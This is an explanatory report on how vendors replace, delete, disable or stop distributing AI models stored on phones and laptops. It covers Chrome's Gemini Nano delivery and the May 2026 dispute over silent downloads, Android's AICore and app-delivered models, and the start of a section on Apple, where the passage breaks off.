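# Remote update, deletion and disablement of on-device AI models

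## What an on-device model is and what it means to withdraw one

An on-device model is an AI model that is stored on a phone, tablet or laptop and runs on that machine's own chips. Such models summarise messages, rewrite text, transcribe speech and check for signs of a scam while someone browses. Many of the people who use one have never heard of it. Google supplies Gemini Nano in Chrome and on Android phones, Apple builds a model into its operating systems, and Microsoft provides Phi Silica for some Windows computers. App developers also add their own models, and anyone with a few spare gigabytes can download one and run it.

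A company may want to withdraw a model after release because it finds, for example, that the model gives bad medical advice or that a simple trick bypasses its safety training. Withdrawal, in the broad sense, means replacing, deleting or disabling the copies people already have, though the European Union's AI Act uses the word more narrowly. How much a company can do remotely depends mostly on how the copy reached the device and whose software manages it.

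### Weights, runtimes and working offline

The core of a model is a file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary*, a policy paper on openly released models (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), describes them as the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves and capture what it has learned. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts these numbers. Afterwards they normally stay the same until someone deliberately changes them. In Chrome, the file is named weights.bin (9to5Google, 2026).

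The weights do nothing without a runtime, also called an inference engine. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, define it as standalone software that can load a transformer-based model (the design behind most current language models) and generate text with it. According to *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), the runtime starts by reading its settings and loading the weights onto the chosen chip, then waits for requests. For each request, it turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights to get a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. It picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

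The choice of runtime affects a model's answers. Pape and colleagues compared five engines with a reference implementation, keeping the weights, prompts, generation settings and hardware the same. One 7-billion-parameter model scored from 61.87 to 78.47 per cent on the same set of school maths problems. Its vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are designed to get a model to disregard its safety training, varied by 8.9 percentage points. They ran the main tests on a data-centre chip, so the gaps on a phone could be larger or smaller. Still, a company can evidently change how a model behaves, for better or worse, without changing its weights. A rollback, which returns devices to an earlier version of a model or of the code that uses it, may therefore have to restore both.

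A cloud model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and the user's device sends requests to them over the internet. The service stops working without a connection, and if the provider changes the model, every user gets the new one with the next request. An on-device model keeps its weights, its runtime and the user's text on one machine, so it can answer offline. Google presents this as an advantage, along with privacy and lower cost, in *Gemini Nano*, a page for Android developers. It also makes withdrawal harder, because a device can keep running the model without ever contacting the vendor.

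A model's size follows from two quantities:

size in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes about 6 GB, the figure that *Optimizing LLMs Using Quantization for Mobile Execution* (2025) gives for a small model from Meta's Llama family. At the same precision, a 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 140 GB, which *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes is too much even for many data-centre chips. Developers shrink models for phones by quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits the 3-billion-parameter model needs about 1.5 GB and at 2 bits about 0.75 GB, though real files tend to be larger because some parts need more precision. Apple (2025) described an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters that it had trained to work at 2 bits. Chrome's model takes up about 4 GB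 once installed, which Google has confirmed, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026).

A typical on-device model has roughly three billion parameters and takes up a few gigabytes, but the range is wide. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) tested models from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on Android. Apple has since announced a 20-billion-parameter model for its most capable devices, which keeps all its weights in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. Size matters for withdrawal because a corrected model is usually another download of several gigabytes, while an instruction to switch off a feature can fit in a few bytes.

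### Replacing, deleting, disabling and stopping downloads

Replacement swaps the faulty weights for a different set. The old model often stays in service while the new one downloads. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), for example, explains that the browser keeps using its current model during the download, and that each update is a complete new file because the weights can differ so much between versions. After the swap, the device has a working model and the feature continues. The device may also keep the old weights for a while if the vendor wants to be able to roll back. Any adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the main model for one task, may need replacing too.

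Deletion removes the model's weights and frees the storage they used. The runtime, the app and the user's settings remain, as does the mechanism that downloaded the model, which can download it again unless someone changes it. Bitdefender, a security company, advises people who do not want Chrome's model to turn the feature off in settings where they can, because deleting the file alone may not be enough. The feature may also keep working after the model is deleted. Google offers app developers a tool that automatically sends requests to its cloud models when the local one is unavailable, so a user might press the same button and get an answer from a different model, with their text sent off the phone.

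Disablement makes a model or feature unusable while the weights stay on the device. The switch may be a user's setting, an employer's policy or a remote flag, which is a setting the device fetches from the vendor's server to turn a feature on or off without new software. Disablement is quick and easily reversed, but its extent is the hardest to judge from the outside. Turning off message summaries does not necessarily stop another app from calling the same model, and a technically skilled user may be able to copy the model file and load it into a different runtime, unless encryption or an unusual format prevents it.

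Stopping new downloads leaves installed copies unchanged. It limits how many more people get the model and prevents a device that has deleted its copy from downloading it again. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down an openly published model, which deters many casual users, but determined users can still find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere.

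Disabling a model can also lead to its deletion. According to Google, when an employer's policy disables the feature in Chrome, the browser also deletes the weights. So when a company announces that it has "disabled" or "removed" a model, readers cannot tell from that word alone whether the file is still on the device.

### Whose copy is it?

The same weights can reach a device in four ways, and the route largely decides who can act on them later.

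A system model is a model that the operating system or browser supplies and manages for many apps to share. Software called a model delivery service fetches, installs, updates and removes it. Sharing means that each app doesn't need its own model. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) argues that limits on memory and bandwidth make it impractical for most apps to download and run their own multi-billion-parameter models. Sharing also gives the platform owner a single place from which to issue instructions. An app developer can stop calling the system model but cannot change its weights.

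Other developers put a model inside the app itself, so the model can change only when the app's version changes. xckevin identifies this as the central difficulty in *Android On-device AI Model Delivery and Version Management*, a practitioner's account of building such a system. If ten apps include the same faulty model, ten developers have to publish an update.

An app can also download its model later. If the app checks a server that the developer runs, the developer can replace the weights without publishing a new version of the app. xckevin describes a project that separated model updates from app releases to do this, and also gained quick rollback. App stores can deliver the model instead. For example, Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* lets a developer package models with an app, have them download on demand, and send different models to different types of device. But even when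 the model file is outside the main app package, updating it may still require a new release of the app.

A user-installed model is one that the user obtained and stored independently of the platform's delivery service. It is usually an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Özcan and colleagues write that such models "come with no undo button". Bengio and colleagues note that the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Pressing runtime makers to block a model would not help much either. Pape and colleagues counted 121 engines that people can host themselves, 120 of them open source. Many are meant for servers, but a user whose usual runtime refused a file would have others to try.

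The boundary between the last two kinds is blurry. Android Authority reported in 2026 that Google had put its AI Edge Gallery app in the main app stores so that phone owners could run the open-weight Gemma 4 model entirely offline. Until then, people had to install software from outside the store to test Google's local models. If an app like this downloads and manages the model file, its developer may be able to replace it, but the developer has no control over a separate copy that the user keeps.

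The table shows who can issue an instruction for each kind of copy. The entries are inferences from who controls the software that handles the file, and a given company may not have built the means to use that control. In the table, "administrator" means whoever runs an employer's or school's managed devices.

| | System model | Shipped inside an app | Downloaded by an app | User-installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
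| Model developer | Only through the platform owner, unless they are the same company | Only through the app developer | Only through the app developer, unless it hosts the file | Can stop its own downloads and offer a new version |
| Platform owner | All four acts | Can stop its store offering the app | Can do the same, and stop delivery if its store hosts the model | Can stop its store offering a runtime |
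| Device maker | Only where its own updates carry the model or the service that manages it | Only for apps it supplies | Only for apps it supplies | Normally nothing |
| App developer | Can stop its own app calling the model | New app version, or a remote flag if the app has one | All four acts, if the app checks for instructions | Can change its own app, but not a separate copy of the file |
| Administrator | Whatever settings the platform offers | Can block or remove the app | Can block or remove the app | Can block the runtime, or delete the file if management tools can find it |
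| User | Settings, and sometimes deletion | Can uninstall the app | Can uninstall the app or clear its data | Can delete the file |

### From the vendor's server to the copy

A vendor may have the authority to issue an instruction that never reaches the device. For the instruction to work, the device must connect to the internet, check in with the right server, accept it and, in some cases, restart. The instruction must also cover the copy in question. A copy is reachable if the vendor's instruction will eventually arrive and take effect on it.

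An imaginary operating-system vendor has a system model, version 7, that summarises messages. Users discover that it sometimes drops the word "not", which turns a pharmacist's warning against taking two medicines together into a recommendation to do so. On Monday the vendor stops offering version 7, publishes a corrected version 8, and sets a remote flag that turns summaries off on any device still running version 7. Some months earlier, the vendor had also published the version 7 weights openly.

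A tablet forgotten in a drawer with a flat battery cannot receive a withdrawal instruction, but this does no harm while it stays there. A phone on a fishing boat is a worse case, because its owner reads downloaded messages every evening and the model keeps producing faulty summaries of them until the boat is back in range.

Most devices do connect, but the vendor's instruction typically stays on a server until a device checks for it, and each device checks on its own schedule. Google says Chrome checks for a new version of its main model when the browser starts. If the imaginary vendor's program works the same way, a person who closes the laptop lid every night and never quits the program could be online for weeks before it checks.

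The device then has to accept what it finds. Update software commonly verifies a digital signature to confirm that the file comes from the vendor, and checks free storage and connection type. One phone has too little space for version 8, and another belongs to a hospital whose administrator holds back all updates for a month of testing. The flag takes up almost no space, so the first phone may well accept it, but the hospital's settings could block the flag as well as the new model.

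On a fourth device, the download finishes on Tuesday, but the runtime loaded version 7 into memory on Sunday and is still using it. Some software can switch models while running. If this software can't, the faulty summaries continue until the user restarts the app or the machine.

An instruction can also fail to cover every copy of a model. The vendor's instruction names version 7 of the system model, but a note-taking app on the same phones includes the openly published version 7 weights in its own package, and a student has saved another copy on a laptop under a new file name. Both devices can connect, check in, accept and restart without fault, and both copies will still drop "not". Waiting eventually solves most of the other problems, but it doesn't fix a copy that the instruction never covered.

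Small losses at each step add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 per cent of the copies that reach each of the five conditions clear it within a week. The vendor has then reached 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent, of all copies. Out of 100 million copies, nearly 23 million would still be running version 7.

The vendor also would not know exactly how many old copies remain. Phones that install version 8 can report the installation, but the tablet in the drawer and the student's laptop report nothing, so the vendor has to estimate the remainder from old download figures.

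## How Chrome delivers, updates and deletes its model

Google's October 2025 guide to model management describes how Chrome downloads Gemini Nano after the browser itself is installed. The guide is for web developers, whose sites can use the model to summarise or correct text through programming interfaces (APIs) built into the browser. It covers downloads that websites trigger in some detail, but has much less on downloads that no website requested. Those downloads became the subject of a public dispute in May 2026.

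### The first download

Usually, a website calls a function such as Summarizer.create(), which asks Chrome to start a session with the model. If the computer has no model yet, Chrome runs a short graphics program called a shader to estimate how fast the graphics chip is. Depending on the estimate, it downloads a variant of Gemini Nano with about 4 billion parameters or one with about 2 billion. Some other computers can run the model on their main processor if they meet separate requirements. Chrome does not download a model to the rest.

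Two people with the same version of Chrome can therefore have different model weights. If Google found a fault in the larger variant, it would have to test the smaller one too, and might need to publish two corrected models.

Google's Help page for Chrome users, which the company revised in the summer of 2026, lists more conditions. According to Digital Trends' *Google quietly rewrote Chrome's AI documentation*, Chrome looks for an unmetered internet connection and about 20 GB of free disk space, including the 4 GB for the model.

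Chrome resumes an interrupted download where it stopped. The download continues if the user closes the tab that started it. If the user closes the whole browser, the download resumes when they reopen it, provided they do so within 30 days. Some APIs, such as the Proofreader API, also need an adapter, which Chrome downloads alongside the main model. Chrome doesn't download adapters for other APIs in advance.

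The guide mentions one exception to the create() rule. A site can call availability() to check whether the model is ready. This call can start a download if it comes shortly after a new user profile starts up and Chrome's scam detection is active.

### Updates and the hot swap

Chrome checks for a new main model at start-up and for new adapters every day. A fault in an adapter could therefore be quicker to fix than one in the main model, although the fix would only help the API that uses that adapter. Each new version of the main model needs a new set of adapters.

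Once the new model has downloaded, Chrome switches to it while the browser is running, which Google calls a hot swap. The next API call goes to the new model, but a request in progress during the switch may fail. The hot swap removes one of the delays in the earlier example, where a faulty model stayed in memory until the user restarted the machine. Chrome also skips the initial disk-space check when a model is already installed, so a laptop that has filled up since the first download may still get the corrected model.

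A user can look up the installed version at chrome://on-device-internals, but a website cannot query it. A developer who knows that one version gives bad answers therefore cannot block only that version, and must either wait for Google to replace it or stop using the model for all of the site's users.

### The Component Updater

A source file from Chromium (2024), the open-source project Chrome is built on, connects the on-device model to Chrome's general delivery system, the Component Updater. Chromium's own description, *Component Updater*, defines it as the piece of Chrome that updates other pieces of Chrome. Those pieces, called components, are usually code libraries or data files. Google can update each one without releasing a new version of the browser.

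Chrome registers its components at or near start-up and begins checking for updates six minutes later, so a shorter session may end before the first check. It checks Google's servers for the latest versions using the Omaha protocol, then downloads any new package and makes it available to the rest of the browser. It leaves long pauses between installing one update and the next.

Each package is a CRX file, a ZIP archive that the publisher digitally signs with a private key. Chrome's installer code holds a hash, or short fingerprint, of the matching public key, and the component's identifier comes from the first half of that hash. Someone who intercepted the download and changed the weights would therefore need Google's private key to make Chrome accept the result.

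To roll back the model, Google would probably have to republish the old weights under a higher version number, because Chrome requests the latest version. This is an inference from the description, which doesn't cover rollbacks.

Chromium's developers say the main drawback of components is that Chrome has to keep working sensibly when one is missing. This requirement means Google can remove the model without breaking the browser, and Chrome already deletes it in several situations.

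### When Chrome deletes the model

Chrome deletes Gemini Nano when free disk space falls below a threshold. Google's guide doesn't give the number, but the blogger Voss puts it at 10 GB. If that is right, a computer with 15 GB free could keep a model it already has but couldn't download one for the first time.

Chrome can also delete the model because of an employer's policy, or because the user hasn't met other eligibility criteria for 30 days. According to the guide, those criteria "may include API usage and device capability". Someone who stops using the features for a month could presumably lose the model, but the guide's wording doesn't make this certain.

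During those 30 days, a model can be on the disk but unusable. The Chromium commit message *fix bug where on-device model isn't available when it should be* describes a computer that had the model installed but was ineligible to use it because of its hardware rating, or performance class. Because of the bug, Chrome didn't make the model available again after the rating improved.

Chrome can delete the model at any moment, even in the middle of a website's session, and doesn't wait for running requests to finish. Any adapters stay on the disk for another 30 days before Chrome deletes them too.

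According to the guide, after the model is deleted, Chrome doesn't download it again until a site or other application calls create(). That could happen soon, because the user only has to visit a page that makes the call. If Google were still offering a faulty version, the same weights could be back the next day.

### The May 2026 dispute

Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist and lawyer, started the dispute on 4 May 2026 with a post titled *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* (Hanff, 2026). He objected that Chrome had put the file on his Mac without asking him. He sets out the evidence on his site, That Privacy Guy.

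Hanff had created a new Chrome profile on 23 April for an automated privacy test. A program opened websites, stayed on each for five minutes and closed Chrome between them. Nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. When he later checked the folder's size, he found 4 GB of model weights in it, and he went to the log where macOS records file changes.

According to the log, Chrome created the model's folder at 16:38:54 on 24 April. About eight and a half minutes later, it unpacked the weights, a manifest and a configuration file into a temporary folder. It moved the weights to their final location at 16:53:22. The whole process took 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Since each visit lasted five minutes, the process probably continued across at least one browser restart, which fits the guide's description of resumable downloads. Chrome unpacked a list of revoked security certificates at the same time as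 the model, which is consistent with delivery through a shared update system.

The version number was 2025.8.8.1141. If the first part is a date, a profile created in April 2026 received a model that Google had packaged the previous August. The guide describes updates as regular, but this suggests they can be many months apart.

An Engadget reporter found the same file on a Mac, in the location Hanff described (*Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*). Sims noted reports of it on Windows and Ubuntu machines too (*Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model*), but neither of his own two Windows 11 computers, both a few years old, was eligible. Google hasn't published how many computers have the model. The lowest of Hanff's three illustrative figures was 100 million, which would mean sending 400 petabytes for a single round of downloads and about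 as much again for each complete replacement.

It is less clear what started the download on Hanff's machine, but a background download that no website requested is more likely than one triggered by a site. Hanff found an active setting called OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload and identified it as the trigger. Chrome's policy text, reproduced in Tenable's *DTBC-0077*, tells administrators that the browser downloads the model automatically unless they forbid it. In June, Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger* described existing code that downloaded it automatically on every eligible device. The profile was only a day old, so the guide's exception could also explain the download if one of the test sites called availability() while scam detection was active, but a log of file changes can't show whether a site did that.

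If so, the create() rule in the guide was incomplete, and the guide's statement that Chrome won't download a deleted model again until a site requests it may also have exceptions.

### Google's reply and the "On-device AI" switch

Google defended the practice in a statement to 9to5Google (*Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI*). It said that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, that the model supported scam detection and tools for developers, and that Chrome would remove it when a device ran low on resources. It added that it had begun giving users a switch to turn off and remove the model in February. The switch existed before Hanff's post. ARY News' *New Google Chrome setting lets you remove on-device AI for scam detection* described it in Canary, an experimental version of Chrome, under the name "On-device GenAI".

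In May many people still didn't have the switch. 9to5Google found it on a Windows computer with Chrome 147 but not on a MacBook with the same version, so Google was probably releasing it in stages through a remote flag. Hanff's profile had a second setting, ShowOnDeviceAiSettings, tied to the same rollout as the background download. He took this to mean that the download could begin before a user had anywhere to refuse it.

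Where the "On-device AI" switch is present, turning it off deletes the model's weights and stops Chrome from downloading or updating them. Some AI features don't rely on the local model and may still run after the user has removed it, according to a Google support page quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. The most prominent of these is probably AI Mode in the address bar, which sends what the user types to Google's servers.

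People who deleted the folder by hand often found that it came back. The guide says that Chrome doesn't automatically download a deleted model again, but this refers to deletions that Chrome carries out itself. Deleting the folder by hand leaves the feature on. Hanff explained that Chrome keeps a separate record of the installation and starts the download again once Google's server next marks the profile as eligible. His file log covers only the first installation, and for the repeated downloads he relied on reports from Windows users. According to Digital Trends, Google has since revised its Help page to say that deleting the files won't stop Chrome from downloading them again, and that the switch is the only supported control for ordinary users.

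Before that revision, Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) had suggested a workaround for people without the switch, which was to disable two experimental settings, restart Chrome, close it and then delete the folder. It warned that a later browser update might reset the settings and bring the model back. Even the official switch applies to only one user on one device, so someone with Chrome on a laptop and a desktop has to turn it off on both.

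Google also changed the description beside the switch. In a follow-up post on That Privacy Guy, Hanff compared two versions of the settings page and found that the newer one omitted the claim that the models run "without sending your data to Google servers". He suggested that the claim might have been wrong, the design might be changing, or Google's lawyers might have become cautious. The two screenshots don't show which explanation is right, and Google still told the press that week that the model worked without sending data to the cloud.

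The June code change, which was still under review when Windows Report found it, would let Chrome wait for signs that a person uses its AI features before downloading the model. The older code for downloading the model automatically would remain, so Google could continue to use it.

### Could Google order a deletion?

Google's guide lists no case in which Chrome deletes the model because Google has told it to. Existing mechanisms could produce much the same result, but the following account of how Google might use them is inference.

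The most direct way for Google to delete the model would be to release a new version of Chrome. Chrome already contains code that deletes the model when a user turns off the switch, and the new version could run that code on every computer, or only on those with a particular faulty model. This would need no special command from a server, but people would have to install the new version and restart.

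Google could also use the 30-day rule to delete the model. If it raised the hardware requirements, or used a remote flag to make a group of users ineligible, Chrome might stop offering them the model and delete it a month later. This depends on whether Chrome treats a change made by Google like a change on the user's side, which the guide doesn't specify. A month is also a long time to leave dangerous weights on a disk, even if nothing in the browser is using them.

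Sending a replacement package would be faster. Google can already send new weights, so in principle it could send a tiny placeholder instead. But Chrome tests the models it receives, and Hanff's profile contained a record of one validation attempt on the new model. If a placeholder failed such a test, Chrome might keep using the old weights.

The package could also change what the model does without removing it. Among the files Hanff saw Chrome unpack was an execution configuration, and Chromium's definition of that format includes settings for each feature that uses the on-device model. Leaving a feature out of the configuration might disable it. But because the configuration came in the same package as the weights, this could mean sending 4 GB to change a few lines. A remote flag would require much less data.

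Chromium's public code offers some evidence that Google plans for removal. The code for another component, an accessibility tool called Screen AI, checks whether a set number of days has passed since the tool was last used and records whether each uninstallation succeeded. If Gemini Nano has something similar, Google could count successful deletions and better estimate how many copies remain.

The folder that holds the on-device model's own code is less conclusive, because file names alone can't show whether the component also accepts a deletion command from Google's servers. In May 2026, Chromium's listing included on_device_model_component.cc, usage_tracker.cc and performance_class.cc. The last two match the usage and hardware criteria in the guide. Google can presumably replace the model and find some way to delete it, but a dedicated remote delete command remains unproven.

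### Edge and Firefox

Microsoft's Edge browser appears to use much the same arrangement. Microsoft documents an administrator's policy with the same name as Chrome's, GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings, and the same two choices, to download the model automatically or not at all. In both browsers, administrators can also block the model by turning off component updates, which suggests that Edge delivers its model through a component system like Chrome's. A computer with a faulty model would presumably not get a corrected one while those updates were off. Microsoft's policy text covers downloads but not whether Edge deletes an installed model when an administrator changes the setting.

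In *Chrome may use an extra 20 gigabytes of storage on your devices*, Brinkmann (2026) reported in August that the two companies had also both sharply raised the free space they require for local AI.

Firefox's developers have sketched a different design. A January 2026 copy of the browser's source code on the code-search site Searchfox had separate functions to install and uninstall the models behind each feature, such as grouping tabs or describing images in PDF files. According to a comment in the code, the models should be installed when a user explicitly enables the feature. This design would let Firefox remove one faulty model and leave the others alone. But the functions were unfinished. The install function only wrote a line to a log, and the uninstall function began with a note about work still to do.

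## How Android manages models through a system service

On Android phones, a system service called AICore does much of what the Component Updater does in Chrome. It downloads Gemini Nano, stores it and runs it for other apps, which all share one copy. In the AI Engineer talk *Gemini Nano on Android* (2026), Oli Gaymond, a product manager for Android AI at Google, estimated that the models Google ships take up about 3 to 4 GB in total.

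### Which apps can use the model

App developers use Gemini Nano through Google's ML Kit GenAI APIs, which offer tasks such as summarising and proofreading. If an app needs the model and the phone doesn't have it, ML Kit downloads it automatically, according to InfoQ (2025). A deleted model could therefore soon return, as in Chrome, if Google still offered it. Some tasks also need their own adapter, which downloads very quickly when the main model is already present, according to sample code on the Android Developers Blog (2025).

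AICore blocks requests from any app that isn't in the foreground and limits how many each app can make, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. Only specific system packages can connect to AICore directly, and Google can change the list of allowed packages only through a full Android update. Ordinary apps have to go through the APIs.

### Downloads through Private Compute Services

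AICore has no direct internet access because it follows the design of Private Compute Core, a closed-off part of Android for features that handle sensitive data, such as microphone audio or screen contents. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022) explains that Google removed the internet permission from these features in Android 12 so that outsiders could check what data left the phone. The features now reach the internet through Private Compute Services, a separate app with public source code.

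That app offers only a few kinds of connection. Phones can contribute to shared statistics and model training without revealing their individual results, and can look up an item in a database without revealing to the server which one. Models come through a one-way channel that limits downloads to a list fixed in advance.

When AICore needs a model, Private Compute Services downloads the file from Google's server and passes it to AICore. Delivering a corrected Gemini Nano therefore depends on both apps. If Private Compute Services stopped working, AICore would presumably keep running the faulty model it already had. Google would need a channel that sends information back from phones, such as the shared statistics, to count how many still run an old version.

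### What needs a full system update

Google can change most of this arrangement without a full system update, which the phone's maker has to prepare and release.

| Part | How it changes | Full system update? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano's weights and adapters | AICore gets them through Private Compute Services | No |
| AICore | Google system services (the Play Store until June 2026) | No |
| Private Compute Services | Google Play | No |
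| List of packages that can connect directly to AICore | New version of Android from the maker | Yes |
| Sensitive permissions that Android grants in advance | New version of Android from the maker | Yes |

The entry for Private Compute Services comes from Bayton's *Private Compute Services*, part of a guide to Android system apps. Google's release notes (2026) list a new version of the app every month from January to May.

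New versions of AICore can take longer to come out. Jetstream (2026) recorded one on 5 February 2026 with 20251113 in its version name, and another four days later with 20260108. If those numbers are build dates, Google released the first version about twelve weeks after building it and the second after about five. Google didn't disclose what either version changed. An emergency fix could presumably skip much of that wait.

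### The June 2026 move to "System Services"

Until June 2026, Google distributed AICore through the ordinary Play Store. According to Jetstream's *Android AICore Migrates to System Services* (2026), a version released around 10 June moved it to "System Services", a list in the phone's settings of apps that Android needs to work properly.

Google's own pages confirm the move but not the date. Google's *AICore Developer Preview* tells developers to update AICore through Google system services. The list of system components that 9to5Google (2026) published in mid-June did not include AICore. By late September, 9to5Google's list included it, with an update that contained "model management enhancements". Jetstream's date is plausible because Google may have been slow to revise the list, but only one report supports that date.

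PiunikaWeb (2023) already called AICore a system app and reported that Android 14 contained a placeholder that Google could fill and update through Play. Jetstream therefore overstates the change when it describes a standard app becoming a system app. Google installs system services updates automatically by default, but most phones also update Play Store apps automatically, so the change probably did little to speed up a withdrawal.

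People who test unreleased models can now leave the test by turning off a switch, which disables the preview models and leaves the ordinary ones working. Under the earlier instructions in Google's *AICore Developer Preview program*, they had to remove all of AICore's updates, reinstall the current version and download the models again.

### A replacement on phones already sold

Google appears to have replaced the main model on at least one range of phones after people had bought them. In July 2026, Google listed the Pixel 9 phones under nano-v2, the second generation of Gemini Nano, and by November it listed them under nano-v3. Developers rely on this listing to know which model their apps will use, so Google has good reason to keep it accurate, but it doesn't prove that every Pixel 9 received new weights. Android Authority had written in May that such an upgrade could come through a system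 update or through AICore, and that users had no control over it.

In November, 27 device models from ten brands still had nano-v2, while the newest Pixels and Samsung foldables had nano-v4. Fixing a single fault might therefore require more than one corrected model, as with Chrome's two variants.

### The three-day copy

When AICore installs a new model, it keeps the old one for up to three days, according to Google's *About Android AICore*. If the new version runs into an error, the phone can switch back at once without downloading gigabytes again. AICore deletes the old model once the system confirms that the update is stable. Google explained this after complaints about storage. Android Authority's *Google finally explains why AICore uses so much storage* (2026) reported that some users had seen AICore take up about 11 GB.

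Google doesn't say what counts as an error. A model that won't load or keeps crashing would likely count, but one that runs smoothly and drops the word "not" from a pharmacist's warning probably wouldn't, because the phone wouldn't detect a problem. Someone at Google would have to notice the fault and instruct phones to switch back. The help page describes an automatic safeguard, and it is unclear whether Google can also trigger it remotely.

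Even if Google can, the three days start at a different time on each phone. Suppose Google sends a new model to 14 million phones, 1 million a day, and discovers a serious fault at the end of the tenth day. Ten million phones have the faulty model by then. At most 3 million of them, those updated in the last three days, still have the old model and could switch back immediately. The other 7 million need a download. Google can keep the faulty model off the remaining 4 million phones by stopping the release.

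Once the old copy is gone, Google has to publish the earlier weights again or send a corrected model. Each phone then downloads the model through Private Compute Services, like any other update, and needs enough space for two models during the download. A 4 GB download takes about 11 minutes at 50 megabits per second, but the wait before the phone checks for an update could easily be longer.

The extra copy can also interfere with a withdrawal. If the old model is faulty, a phone that has installed the corrected model may keep the faulty weights for up to three more days, and could revert to them if the corrected model causes an error.

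It isn't clear who at Google is accountable for such changes. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, reviewed the public documentation for AICore and three other systems. Both work at Google, but they used no confidential information and didn't write on the company's behalf. Their lowest positive rating for accountability required a named owner or a specific commitment to review changes or give users recourse. They left AICore's rating undetermined. One of the two initial scorers had given it the lowest positive rating, and the other had found the evidence insufficient.

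### Models that Google Play delivers with an app

AICore doesn't manage models that developers supply with their own apps. A developer who uses Play for On-device AI puts the model in an AI pack, which Google Play can deliver with the app, in the background right after installation, or when the app requests it.

Google updates AI packs together with the app. To correct a faulty model, the developer publishes a new version of the app, and Google Play sends only the parts of the files that have changed. The developer can try the new version on a small share of users first. A download larger than 200 MB waits until the phone is on Wi-Fi or the user agrees to use mobile data.

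An app can also delete a pack without replacing it by calling removePack(), which schedules the removal. The developer must either have built that call into the app beforehand, perhaps tied to a remote flag, or publish an update that contains it. The developer can also change which phones get the model. Google Play can send an empty pack to phones outside the groups a developer has chosen, so a developer could presumably remove a model from phones with a certain chip if the fault appeared only on those phones.

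Some models are too large for Google's limits of 1.5 GB per pack and 4 GB for the whole app, both measured after compression. In a test described in *Delivering Large LLMs via Google Play AI Pack* (2026), two packs of language models were each over the pack limit, and the whole app was over 4 GB.

### Models from a developer's own server

A developer can host the model file on a server if the model is larger or needs to be changed quickly. xckevin says an app release usually takes a week or more, including the store's review, a gradual rollout and the wait for users to update. With a server, the app can check the current version number when it starts, download the new file, verify that it arrived intact and switch to it.

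How well this works depends on the developer's code. An app that checks each time it opens can catch a faulty model before the user uses it, if the phone is online and the app waits for the response. If an app downloads its model once and never checks again, it will keep a faulty model until the developer publishes a new version of the app. The developer also has to decide whether to store an older model on the phone for rollback, because AICore's three-day copy covers only models that AICore manages.

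### When an app changes or leaves the store

An app update replaces the app's code but normally leaves the files in its private storage. If the app downloaded a model from the developer's server, the new version has to delete that file itself, or the old weights will stay on the phone unused. Uninstalling the app deletes its private storage, including any model there, but a copy that the app or the user saved in a shared folder can remain.

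When an app leaves Google Play, people who already have it usually keep it and its model, unless Google's Play Protect scanner classifies the app as harmful. Removal can make a faulty model harder to fix. If Google also stops distributing the app's updates, the developer can no longer send a corrected AI pack and has to rely on a remote flag or a server, if the app uses one.

### What Samsung and other makers control

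Phone makers decide whether to build AICore into a phone, and they prepare the phone's full system updates. Google uses access to its newest features as an incentive. According to 9to5Google, a phone must have AICore with nano-v3 or later and at least 12 GB of memory to offer Gemini Intelligence, Google's most advanced set of AI features for Android, and the phone's maker must provide five Android upgrades and six years of security updates.

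Once a phone has AICore, Google can probably replace Gemini Nano without waiting for the manufacturer, because updating the model's weights or AICore itself doesn't require a full system update. Manufacturers may still influence when a new generation arrives. Some recent phones still had older models, and Android Authority couldn't establish in May whether the cause was technical limits, commercial decisions or the manufacturers' own effort.

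Phone makers also supply their own models. Samsung announced its Gauss models in 2023, and Samsung updates many of its apps through its Galaxy Store. A new version of Gemini Nano would not change a Samsung model, so Samsung would have to correct that model through its own app or system updates. Two summary features on the same Galaxy phone could therefore need fixes from different companies.

### Android without Google services

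Google offers system services updates only for devices it has certified. Many Android phones, including most sold in mainland China, lack Google's services, so Google can't use AICore to update or remove a model on them. The phone's maker manages any system model, and app developers can still deliver their own models through another store or from their own servers.

When a sideloaded app requests an AI pack on a phone that has Google Play, Google Play may first ask the user for confirmation. If the user agrees, Google Play updates the app, which then has to request the pack again.

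Google also blocks Gemini Nano on phones with an unlocked bootloader, the start-up software that normally loads only approved versions of Android. People unlock it to install modified systems. Beebom Gadgets reports that apps on these phones get an error when they request the model. The apps can't use it through AICore, but its weights could still be on the phone.

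## How Apple ties its models to operating-system releases

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, relies partly on models stored on the user's device. The device downloads them separately from the rest of the operating system, but its system version determines which models it gets. Apple's documented practice is to change the model when the user installs a system update, whereas Google can replace Gemini Nano without a new version of Chrome or Android.

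### Sealed disk images

New iPhones with iOS 26 came without the Apple Intelligence models. According to iDrop News' *Apple Resolves Issues with AI Models in iPhone 17 Lineup*, Apple left them out because of their size, and the phone downloaded them once Apple Intelligence was on. In version 27, Apple automatically makes the features available on eligible devices after the system update.

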